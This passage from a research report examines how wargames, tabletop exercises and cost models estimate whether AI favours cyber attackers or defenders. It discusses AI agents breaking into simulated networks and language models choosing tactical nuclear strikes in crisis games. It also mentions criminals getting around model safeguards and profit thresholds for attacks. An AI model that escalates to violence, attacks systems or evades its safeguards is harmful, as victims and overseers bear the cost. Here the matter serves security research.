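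The success rate also can't be applied to real attacks without adjustment. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, because AI can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts still had not seen exploitation rise as fast as the discovery of flaws. Perhaps the most capable models had not reached many criminals, or defenders were patching fast enough, or victims had not yet noticed the intrusions. Each explanation implies a different balance between attackers and defenders, and twelve successes out of twelve on a simulated network are compatible with all of them.

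## Wargames and tabletop exercises

Players in a wargame decide whether to attack, whereas the organizers of a live exercise have already decided that there will be an attack. Each player has a role, such as the leader of a ransomware gang or the director of a hospital, with a limited budget and incomplete information about the other side. Players choose whether to attack, patch, disclose a breach, retaliate or wait, and face the consequences in the next turn.

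A tabletop exercise is usually less structured than a wargame. Participants discuss what they would do as a crisis unfolds, and often nobody plays the attacker. But organizers use both names loosely, and *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) counts everything from small seminars to large multi-day games as wargames.

In a seminar game, experts or officials talk through a scenario, usually only once. In a repeated experimental game, many groups play the same short game while researchers vary one condition. Researchers can replace the players with language models, which makes it easier to run hundreds of games, but people might act differently.

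### One game from scenario to analysis

On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a cyber game for members of two US House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that a bipartisan group played the US government, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

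In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China's military was effectively quarantining Taiwan, and US intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

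In the first of three moves, the lawmakers spread their tokens widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. The lawmakers then protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again, along with the logistics software and IT companies that shippers rely on. In the last move, it targeted the data that AI logistics tools use to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

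CSIS concluded that each defensive choice revealed the lawmakers' priorities, so the attacker could move to whatever they had neglected. It recommended that the government protect the commercial software behind military logistics as well as the ports. CSIS also says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. That claim is too strong, because nobody compared the agent's moves with those of Chinese planners facing the same choices.

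### How umpires decide what works

Many moves in a wargame require judgment. If a player tries to bribe a bank's network administrator, for example, somebody has to decide whether it works, which wargamers call adjudication. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) traces adjudication back to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian wargame of the 1820s in which umpires consulted tables and rolled dice. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgment because the tables were too slow.

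Handbooks now call adjudication rigid when fixed tables determine the result and free when an umpire uses judgment. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules supply a result that the umpire may change. A panel can also set the odds of success. Its members estimate the probability independently, they all reveal their estimates at the same time, and the panel uses the median.

Epstein tested how the method of ruling affects the consistency of AI models acting as umpires. The test used 378 actions from nine scripted games about a real incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For each action, the umpire set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach, either by adjusting a number from the rulebook or by choosing one itself. Epstein then asked the same AI umpire to rule again, keeping the die rolls fixed. The second ruling changed 3 to 6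 percent of outcomes when the umpire adjusted the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 percent when it chose its own. An outcome changes only when the roll falls between the old number and the new one, so a 15 percent rate means that the chance of success moved by roughly 15 percentage points on average.

Totals can change little even when many individual outcomes change. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals canceled out. Individual conclusions are more sensitive to changed rulings. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often it appeared.

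Epstein measured whether umpires were consistent but not whether they were right, and human umpires may differ from AI ones. Still, the results support the view, which Epstein takes from the wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin, that the umpire is a game's dominant player. The umpire decides which moves work, and therefore what the other players have to respond to.

### The circularity problem

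In the CSIS game, the designers' rule is that winning a target takes a three-token lead, so an attacker needs six tokens to win a target that the defender guards with three. If someone used the game to measure the offense-defense balance, this two-to-one ratio of attacker to defender tokens would come from the rule rather than from anything learned by playing.

The overall result also depends on this rule. If each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on each of the ten targets, an attacker who sees this can win five. If the required lead were one token, the attacker could win seven, and if it were nine, only two. The order of play matters too, because the agent moved after the lawmakers had placed their tokens and could always aim for weakly defended targets. Real attackers can often scout a target's defenses first, but the order is still an assumption that favors offense.

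A wargame can't measure how strong attack is if its designers set that strength in the rules. This is the central problem with using wargames to estimate the balance between attack and defense.

A scenario can assume its own conclusion even if it contains no numbers. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes an April 2026 exercise to which the Army invited technology executives. The organizers assumed that an adversary's AI was attacking Army networks faster than human defenders could respond, and asked participants which AI tools would give the defenders an advantage. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the exercise has led the Army to consider giving its defensive AI agents more autonomy, especially in wartime. That may be sensible, but the exercise is not evidence that human defenders are too slow, because the organizers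 assumed they were. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) complains that news media similarly treat cyber-catastrophe scenarios as evidence of the threat.

Wargame designers can vary the strength of attack and watch how people's decisions change. For example, CSIS could run its game with required leads of one, three and nine tokens. If most groups of lawmakers neglected commercial software under all three rules, that finding would not depend on how strong the designers had made attack. If they neglected it only when attack was weak, researchers would learn how the balance affects defenders' choices. Either way, the game would measure what people do at a given balance, and other methods would have to estimate the balance itself.

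Researchers have already used wargames to study whether having different nuclear weapons changes players' decisions. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, by Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, describes a game built for experiments. In more than 200 plays of SIGNAL, the only nuclear weapons players had were high-yield. In more than 200 others, they also had nuclear weapons with more tailored effects. The additional weapons made no statistically significant difference to nuclear use. The rules fixed what each weapon could do, so the experiment provides evidence about players' decisions but not about how well the weapons would work.

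### What games can prove

*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends wargames for studying how people make decisions, particularly in rare events that leave little evidence. For example, researchers can watch twenty groups of officials work through a simulated pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, although they could not observe twenty real ones. The paper also emphasizes ecological validity, meaning that the setting resembles the one in which people would really decide.

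Letchford and colleagues object that traditional wargames have often been one-offs without rigorous data collection. After a single game, nobody can tell whether the outcome came from the scenario, the umpire or one forceful participant. Their work and *Next-generation wargames*, by Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, are part of a movement toward games that produce enough data for statistical analysis.

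The two positions are compatible, but few games satisfy both. A game short enough for hundreds of people to play leaves out much of what makes a crisis difficult, and ministers will rarely play a realistic game twice. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reviewed games whose designers called them analytic, meaning designed like experiments, and found that most lacked adequate statistical tests, control groups or checks for bias.

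### Seminar games about outbreaks and cyberattacks

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, ran a biological exercise at the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 senior leaders and experts took part. In the scenario, an extremist group posed as a biotechnology startup and used AI design tools to engineer a virus. The participants held three discussions as the fictional outbreak grew from about 55,000 cases and 821 deaths at the first to more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths at the last, set 13 months later.

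The designers had fixed the death toll in advance, so nothing the participants said could change it. They had also decided how much AI helped each side. In the scenario, AI enabled the attackers to engineer the virus and sped up work on a vaccine, but the vaccine became available only after the virus had spread worldwide. The death toll is therefore not evidence that AI favors offense in biology, because the designers could have made AI appear to favor defense by having the vaccine arrive a year earlier.

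Two of the exercise's findings are that such an attack is plausible and that AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons. The participants' expertise gives these views some support, but the exercise adds no evidence for them because its scenario assumed both. The group also saw a need for an official international forum to coordinate the response to such risks. This finding is more informative because the lack of a forum is easier to notice when people have to decide whom to call.

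*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology scenario that RAND ran ten times with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Participants' recommendations consistently depended on a few judgments, including whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular groups. Better biological surveillance and early warning emerged as the most urgent need. Running the scenario ten times makes it less likely that these disagreements came from one unusual group. But the researchers did not randomly vary AI's strength, so they could not test how much it affected the recommendations.

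Cyber exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France put more emphasis on delay. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each country acted as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so restricting FlowGPT would no longer solve the problem.

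Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also didn't know which critical systems were most exposed, and they depended on the developer for information about its own model. International negotiations were too slow to help. The exercises are better evidence about defenders than about AI's offensive power, because the organizers chose the attacks but not the officials' hesitant responses. The exercises did not test whether a government with clear thresholds would have acted sooner, which the organizers could have done by running half of the sessions with thresholds already in place.

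### An experiment with 214 experts

Random assignment is possible even with experienced players. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 people with national security backgrounds formed 48 teams and advised a US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Each team first recommended how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's stated accuracy and its crew's level of training. The weapon then misfired, causing Chinese casualties, and each team planned its next step against a China that was trying either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

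China's attitude affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. If that holds more widely, people deciding whether to escalate may pay more attention to what they think the opponent wants than to how good the technology is. However, 48 teams are too few to rule out a sizable effect of accuracy or training. With 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 40 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

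Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game, with 80 simulated games per setup. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. The same was true of only 10 actions for the newer GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated teams from all three models were more likely than the human teams to hold fire unless fired upon, and those from GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. The simulated players hardly disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious flaw if the aim is to simulate different kinds of attacker.

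### Language models as players

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings and choices as groups of students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent of the time in the second.

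Each menu had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students' choice about 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models were predicting the students' choices little better than chance, if at all. Part of the drop occurred because the simulation with the highest agreement, about a wildfire, had only one round and so didn't contribute to the second-round figure. The study also doesn't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first, and without that figure it is hard to know how much agreement to expect from a good simulation of people.

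Models' willingness to attack can also depend on how designers set up the game. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. Both sides moved at the same time, and each chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. League and Dawson note that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of these games. In their own crisis game with AI players, the two countries avoided war, even after one received additional nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that country to resolve a border dispute on its own terms.

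They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they don't claim to know what caused the difference. But the comparison shows how circularity can affect motives as well as weapons. If a designer's instructions can turn a cautious player into one that uses nuclear weapons, the share of games in which a model attacks is weak evidence of how many real governments or criminals would.

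Scoring also assumes that peaceful actions can offset violent ones. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) partly repeats an earlier experiment in which a model played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Scores run from −2 for a peaceful action, such as opening negotiations, to 60 for nuclear escalation. A country that opened negotiations 30 times and launched one nuclear strike would score zero in total, the same as a country that had done nothing notable.

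A safer use of a language model is to have it play the opponent while researchers study the people on the other side. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which human players representing NATO faced an AI-run Russia in the Arctic for five turns, covering about 24 hours. The organizers deliberately gave both sides incomplete information and checked whether the AI's behavior fitted recognizable patterns of Russian strategy. A plausible opponent that is available at any time makes it much easier to run the same game with many groups, although passing this check doesn't mean the AI can predict what Russia would do.

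### Designing a more informative game

Researchers could study how AI changes decisions by having teams play criminals choosing whether to attack a hospital, with some teams randomly assigned to have AI. They would set the AI's effect in the rules, such as halving the time needed to break in, and vary the size of that effect between sessions. The hospital's team should also have AI in only some games, as in the four-cell design for trials.

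Such an experiment needs many teams. Suppose 40 percent of the criminal teams attack when they have ordinary tools and 60 percent attack when they have AI. Detecting that difference 80 percent of the time would take about 95 teams in each group. The total, about 190, is four times as many teams as Lamparth and colleagues had.

Online games make large samples affordable. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 people who worked in software and IT each played 40 rounds of a network defense game against an AI attacker. This produced 3,200 decisions, although decisions by the same person are not independent. Participants chose which of two versions to join, but assigning them at random would have taken almost no effort.

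Representative players are harder to find. Reddie (2024) lists the difference between elite and non-elite players among the open questions in wargaming. An IT worker may be a good stand-in for a small company's network administrator but a poor one for a minister, and neither the IT worker nor the minister has much in common with a member of a ransomware gang. Researchers can at least run the same game with several kinds of player and see whether the results change.

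Researchers who run a wargame should publish its rules and every ruling, with the umpire's reasons, so that others can rerun the game under different assumptions. Epstein recommends reporting how many rulings each conclusion depends on and how often an umpire rules differently on the same situation. If AI changes the attack rate by 10 percentage points but the umpire's odds vary by 15 points when it judges the same situation again, readers need both numbers.

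### What games can add to an estimate

Unlike live exercises, games can help estimate how many attacks would be attempted, because players decide whether attacking is worthwhile. They are better at showing how that decision changes than at measuring how often attackers would choose to attack. As League and Dawson point out, games push players toward action, and nobody who plays a criminal risks prison. If 60 percent of teams attack a hospital in a game, the share of real gangs that would could be far smaller. A rise from 40 to 60 percent when players get AI is more useful evidence, though mainly of the direction of the effect.

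Games can also help estimate how quickly people respond to an attack, which affects *d*, the probability that defenders stop it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's undefended network. If managers in a realistic game typically take 20 hours to agree to disconnect their systems, they will usually be too late, however good their detection software is. To measure this delay, organizers have to run the game in real time and make players get the approvals they would need at work. Games in which each turn represents a day or a month can reveal that two agencies each expected the other to act, but not how many hours they lost.

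A wargame cannot measure how likely a real attack is to succeed. If 70 percent of the attacks in a game succeed, that figure depends on which attacks the players chose, the odds that the designers and umpires assigned to them, and the dice rolls.

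## Cost models of attack and defense

Cost models estimate Y/X, the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. The result depends heavily on which costs the modeler includes. For example, two researchers estimated the cost of Stuxnet, the US-Israeli computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Malone (2012) estimated that the attackers spent $4.7 million and Iran spent $34.3 million on defense. This gives a Y/X of 0.14, which strongly favors offense. Slayton estimated that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, which gives a Y/X of around 10 and favors defense.

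### Two prices for Stuxnet

Malone's figure for the attack covers four years of US government salaries for ten computer specialists ($3.5 million), their computing ($242,000) and one centrifuge for testing ($20,000), plus 25 percent for secrecy. Iran publishes no comparable security budget, so Malone averaged three rough estimates of its yearly nuclear spending, which ranged from $224 million to $826 million. Malone assumed Iran spent 7.8 percent of that average on security, the same share as the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons program.

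The two researchers roughly agree about the cost of the defense, since $34.3 million is in the tens of millions. They disagree almost entirely about the cost of the attack. Slayton's policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) identifies intelligence as the main expense. To damage the centrifuges without anyone noticing, the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure inside them. People seldom store such details on computers, so the attackers needed human spies. Malone mentions extensive reconnaissance but assigns it no cost.

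Slayton's estimate is more believable because it covers more of the operation, but it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Slayton did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such estimates are, even for one of the most closely studied cyberattacks in history. Press estimates are even higher. In *Stuxnet*, Cluley discusses a Dutch news report and asks in the headline whether the worm cost a billion dollars to develop.

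Malone's defense figure has problems too. It includes guards and fences, which is reasonable because Natanz had no internet connection and physical security helped keep malware out. But at the US agency, only about 3 percent of security spending went to information security. If the same was true in Iran, cyber defense cost about $1.1 million, and the attack cost four times as much. Malone also compared four years of attack with one year of defense. Four years of Iranian security spending would come to $137 million. Depending on these choices, Malone's data can support anything from 24 cents to $29 of defense per dollar of offense.

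Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. At that value, an attack costing $300 million would pay for itself by delaying the program 11 days. Slayton estimates that the actual delay was less than three months and considers the attack relatively ineffective, but even a short delay could have been worth the money.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is likely an outlier, an enormous operation against an isolated plant with rather cheap security. Slayton replied that researchers also study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, which were also atypical. This justifies studying Stuxnet but not applying its cost ratio to ransomware, since Slayton's own analysis finds that sabotaging machinery costs far more than breaking into a computer network.

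### Estonia and the cost of a standing budget

Malone's other case gives a much more extreme ratio. In spring 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers used botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to overwhelm the country's websites with traffic. The sites of ministries, banks and news organizations went down repeatedly for weeks.

A botnet of 10,000 computers rented for about $500 a day in 2006. Using a security company's records of the attacks between May 3 and May 11, Malone priced 86 of them at $125, $250 or $500 each, depending on how much traffic they sent. The total was $18,000, which Malone multiplied by four to cover the whole month, giving $72,000.

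Malone estimated that Estonia's government spent $25.8 million a year on defense, assuming that it devoted the same share of its budget to computer security as the US government did in 2011. Adding estimates for two banks and three news organizations brought the total to $30.5 million, or $424 of defense spending for each dollar spent on the attack.

This ratio is wrong because the $30.5 million paid for protection against many threats, including theft from bank accounts and spying on government email. If Estonia had spent another $30.5 million encrypting its tax records, Malone's ratio would have doubled to 1 to 848, even though the country's websites would have been just as easy to overwhelm.

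Correcting the period to one month cuts the budget to about $2.5 million and the ratio to 1 to 35. Nobody knows how much of that money went to protection against floods of traffic, but if it was 5 percent, the ratio falls to 1 to 1.8.

Even a correct share would only measure what Estonia spent, which didn't keep the websites running. A more useful figure would be what it needed to spend to keep them up, perhaps by buying spare capacity or paying a company to filter the traffic. Suppose $200,000 would have been enough. An attack costing $72,000 would then have failed, so Y/X at that level of defense would be above 0.36. The attackers' spending may also overstate what they needed, since a smaller attack might have worked.

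Malone's thesis also gives a ratio of 1 to 1.3 for a cheap attacker against a cheaply defended company, 1 to 50 for the same attacker against an expensively defended one, and 1 to 132 for all attackers against all US companies. The last figure implies that the companies spend around $1.7 trillion on cybersecurity, which Malone admits seems high. Malone also warns that the model's staff costs are uncertain and that it assumes every company buys every type of defense.

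### What to count

A cost model should count marginal costs, meaning what each side spends because of the attack in question. For the defender, this is the additional cost of stopping that attack, given the protection it already has.

The attacker's costs should cover the full operation, including gathering intelligence, failed attempts, and turning a break-in into money or some other result. The defender's costs should include staff time and business lost while systems are down for repairs. The model should also include what a successful attack is worth to the attacker and what it would cost the victim. These amounts can be very different. A gang might collect a $20,000 ransom from a clinic that loses $60,000 in canceled appointments and repairs.

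Some defense spending covers several threats at once, and a cost model should report it separately. Suppose a hospital's security team costs $300,000 a year and deals with ransomware, payment fraud and stolen laptops. Charging the full amount to each threat would count it three times, while charging a third to each would be arbitrary. It is better to report the $300,000 once and then list the extra spending each threat causes. If the hospital buys a $40,000 filter because of AI-written phishing emails, the added cost of defending against those emails is $40,000.

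Organizations also share defenses. Mozilla pays once to fix a flaw in Firefox for every user, but each organization still pays to install the update. A model of one hospital should count the cost of installation but not the cost of Mozilla's engineers, while a model of society should count both.

### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

Even a correct ratio applies only to a particular level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* explains why with a model of zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a program, *A* the number the attacker can expect to find and *D* the number the defender can expect to find and repair. As long as neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

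A × (N − D) ÷ N

The fraction (N − D) ÷ N is the share of flaws that the defender missed. Setting the result to 1 gives A = N ÷ (N − D), the effort an attacker needs to expect one usable flaw. The table shows A for a program with ten flaws, assuming both sides need the same effort to find a flaw.

| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one usable flaw | Y/X |
|---|---|---|
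| 1 | 1.1 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| More than 9 | No amount is enough | – |

(Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's investment by the attacker's, so their ratio is the inverse of Y/X.)

The defender's first repairs do little because the attacker can use any of the many flaws that remain. Going from one repair to five costs the defender five times as much but less than doubles the attacker's cost. Later repairs do much more. The ninth doubles the attacker's cost because it leaves only one flaw, and the attacker has to search the whole program to be sure of finding it. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, where the second half adds much more protection than the first because an invader can walk around a wall that covers only half the border.

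Suppose each side could find two of the ten flaws without AI, so the attacker could expect 1.6 usable flaws. The attacker can expect 2.4 if AI helps each side find six flaws, but only 0.9 if it helps each side find nine. A modest improvement in AI can therefore favor attackers even if a larger one would favor defenders.

The simple model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides use similar AI and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the table suggests. Defenders do worse if programmers add flaws faster than anyone can remove them, because they then never get close to finding all the flaws.

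Heavy investment may not favor defenders in every kind of defense. *The Adversarial Discount* models an attacker whose AI can both strengthen attacks and make the defender's AI less effective. The more a company relies on defensive AI, the more an attacker gains by undermining it, so the defender's early advantage can shrink as the company invests more. The two models probably describe different defenses, because a repaired flaw normally stays repaired, while attackers can learn to fool an AI system that looks for suspicious behavior.

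### What AI attacks cost in tests

When an attacker uses an AI agent, the computing cost is easy to measure because the model's provider charges per token. In AISI's test on its Zero Energy range, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the fastest run at about $50.

Since all twelve runs succeeded, the cost of a run was also the cost of a success. Usually it is higher:

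Cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's runs of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85, $46 or $1.19 each, depending on the model. These prices are per attempt, so a model with cheaper runs can still cost more per success. If the $1.19 model succeeded once in 100 attempts, each success would cost $119, more than with an $85 model that always succeeded.

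A higher success rate can lower the cost per success even if prices stay the same. Irregular tested models on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On the challenges it rates as hard, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attempt costs the same with either model, the cost per success falls by 56 percent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper, assuming equal token prices.

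Costs do not fall with every new model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the average cost per success was about the same as with GPT-5.5, or slightly higher. This average can rise because a model has improved, as when it solves every task the old model did at the same price and also solves some harder tasks that take longer. The average excludes tasks that no model solves. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of Irregular's "Elite" challenges, so there is no cost per success for attacks of that difficulty.

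### Pricing exploits of financial software

Smart contracts differ from the targets in most cyber tests because a successful attack on them has an obvious cash value. They are programs that run on a blockchain and control digital money, and the exchanges and lending services built from them hold billions of dollars in total. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that they suit this kind of research because a contract given the same starting conditions and transactions always produces the same result. Researchers can therefore copy a real contract into an isolated environment, let an AI agent attack it and measure how much money the agent would have taken. In a real attack, the loss is often instant and irreversible.

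The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes A1, an AI system that searches for flaws on its own and runs its attacks against real blockchain states to confirm that they would make a profit. Confirming a profit is a stricter measure of success than finding a flaw, because many flaws are not worth exploiting.

*CyberChainBench* (2026) tested several models on real smart contract vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.7 made the most simulated profit, $45.5 million, at an average cost of $4.45 per case. DeepSeek V4 made $44.7 million at $0.37 per case. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92 per case but scored about half as high as either of them on exploitation, so more expensive models were not reliably better at attacking.

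On these tasks, the models were much worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them to steal money. The best at repairs, Opus 4.7, produced a working patch in 21.3 percent of cases and in 11.1 percent of the hardest ones. Gemini's patches blocked 98.9 percent of attacks, but only 1.1 percent of the patches passed the full test, because the rest broke the contract for ordinary users.

Dividing $44.7 million by a few dollars in fees would greatly exaggerate what a thief could earn per dollar spent. The benchmark's contracts were already known to be vulnerable, while a real attacker has to search through many that are not. If one contract in 1,000 had a usable flaw, the attacker would spend an average of $370 at DeepSeek's price to reach each flawed contract. If the model could exploit about a third of those flaws, each success would cost about $1,100. Thieves also compete, and only the first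 to exploit a flaw gets the money.

*BountyBench* (2025) measured the monetary value of defensive work using bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws. The AI agents completed repairs worth $69,508 in total, but this counts the same bounty again each time another agent earned it. With each bounty counted once, the total was $14,793.50. On the same basis, finding flaws earned $5,825, or $8,830 when the agents knew which type of flaw to look for.

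A bounty is a poor measure of how much a repair is worth. A company might pay $1,000 for a report that prevents a $1 million theft, or the same amount for a report of a flaw that no criminal would have used. *BountyBench* gives the cost of exploiting flaws but not the value of doing so. *CyberChainBench* values attacks in dollars but scores repairs by how many worked. Neither benchmark therefore provides enough data to compare the monetary value of attack and defense, and combining them would mean comparing different software and different generations of AI.

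### Why the price of a model is not the cost of an attack

The $168 cost of running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy covered only part of an attack. A criminal would also have to find a victim, get a first foothold, and either get around the model's safeguards or obtain a model without them. After the break-in, a ransomware gang has to negotiate with the victim, collect the money and hide where it came from. All of this takes work and carries a risk of arrest.

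Suppose an attack used to cost $5,000, of which $4,000 paid for a skilled hacker and $1,000 for everything else. If an AI agent does the hacker's work for $170, the total cost falls to $1,170. This makes the whole attack 77 percent cheaper, even though the hacking is 96 percent cheaper. Even a free model could not bring the total below $1,000 unless AI also reduced the other expenses.

The token price can differ from what an attacker pays. Someone using a stolen account may pay nothing for the model, while someone running a downloaded model must pay for hardware. Token prices also change for commercial reasons, so a price cut can make an attack cheaper without any change in what AI can do.

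*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argues, partly on economic grounds, that AI will probably favor attackers in the short term. It also found that criminals were already using AI widely to deceive people, while most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research settings. The finding predates agents that could take over a simulated company network, but it fits the cost argument, because a fraudster who needs only a convincing message has fewer other expenses than a gang that has to break into a network.

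### A break-even model

Cheaper attacks matter most if they make new victims worth attacking. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organizations have relied on a shortage of skilled attackers for protection. For example, expert hackers may have ignored a poorly defended software company with 50 employees because they had richer targets. Irregular works in AI security and stands to benefit if companies worry about this, but simple arithmetic supports the argument.

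Let *p* be the probability that an attempt succeeds and the attacker gets paid, *V* the amount the attacker collects and *C* the full cost of an attempt. On average, attacking is profitable if

pV > C

The smallest target worth attacking is therefore one that would pay C ÷ p.

As an illustration, suppose *p* is 0.02, so one attempt in 50 ends in payment, and each attempt costs $5,000. The attacker then needs victims who would pay at least $250,000. If AI cuts the cost to $170, the minimum falls to $8,500, but this assumes that AI removes nearly all the costs of an attack. If $1,000 of other expenses remains, as in the earlier example, the minimum is $58,500.

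If the minimum payment that makes an attack worthwhile falls, many more companies can become targets. Malone's thesis reproduces US census figures for 2010, when 17,236 companies had at least 500 employees and about 2.16 million had at least five. If only the larger companies could pay $250,000 but all 2.16 million could pay $8,500, a drop in the minimum from the higher amount to the lower would increase the number of worthwhile targets 125-fold. The number of attacks might grow much less, because a gang with few negotiators can extort only a limited number of companies at a time and will still attack the richest first.

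The formula needs a different test for attackers who don't want money. For a terrorist group, the test compares its budget with C ÷ p, the expected cost of one success.

### Adding the defender's patching costs

Defenders can make attacks less profitable by reducing *p*, the attacker's chance of success, but they usually have to pay for every machine they protect. Suppose a clinic has 40 computers, and patching each one costs $50 a year in staff time and interruptions, or $2,000 in total. Patching reduces *p* from 0.02 to 0.005. A successful attack would cost the clinic $60,000 and earn the attacker a $20,000 ransom.

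When an attempt costs $5,000, no profit-seeking criminal would attack this clinic, since the expected ransom is $400. At $170 per attempt, the attack becomes profitable. If the clinic can expect one attempt a year, patching costs $2,000 and reduces its expected loss by $900, so it is not worthwhile. With five attempts a year, the reduction is $4,500 and patching is worthwhile. Cheaper attacks can therefore lead defenders to spend more, and that spending is a cost of AI even if no attack succeeds.

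AI can also reduce the cost of patching, which is how the model accounts for a defender's gains. If AI cuts the cost per machine from $50 to $10, the clinic pays $400 a year, and patching is worthwhile even with one expected attempt.

After patching, the attacker's expected ransom is $100, less than the $170 cost of an attempt. But criminals often can't tell whether a clinic has patched until they attack it. If they choose clinics at random, their expected ransom depends on the average *p*. With half of all clinics patched, the average is 0.0125 and the expected ransom is $250, still more than the cost of an attempt. About 77 percent of clinics would have to patch to make random attacks unprofitable. Each clinic's patching therefore helps protect the others, but no clinic has a reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to patch.

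### How much depends on the chance of success

The minimum worthwhile target is very sensitive to *p*, as the table shows for three costs per attempt.

| Chance of success (*p*) | C = $5,000 | C = $1,170 | C = $170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $2,500,000 | $585,000 | $85,000 |
| 0.01 | $500,000 | $117,000 | $17,000 |
| 0.02 | $250,000 | $58,500 | $8,500 |
| 0.05 | $100,000 | $23,400 | $3,400 |
| 0.10 | $50,000 | $11,700 | $1,700 |

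If *p* stays the same, cutting the cost from $5,000 to $170 divides the minimum by about 29. A researcher can estimate this relative change without knowing *p*, so it is more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

But AI may also change *p*. For example, a cheap agent may set off more alarms than a careful human expert. If *p* falls from 0.02 to 0.002 as the cost falls to $170, the minimum still drops from $250,000 to $85,000. To cancel the cost reduction, *p* would have to fall to 0.00068, or about one success in 1,470 attempts.

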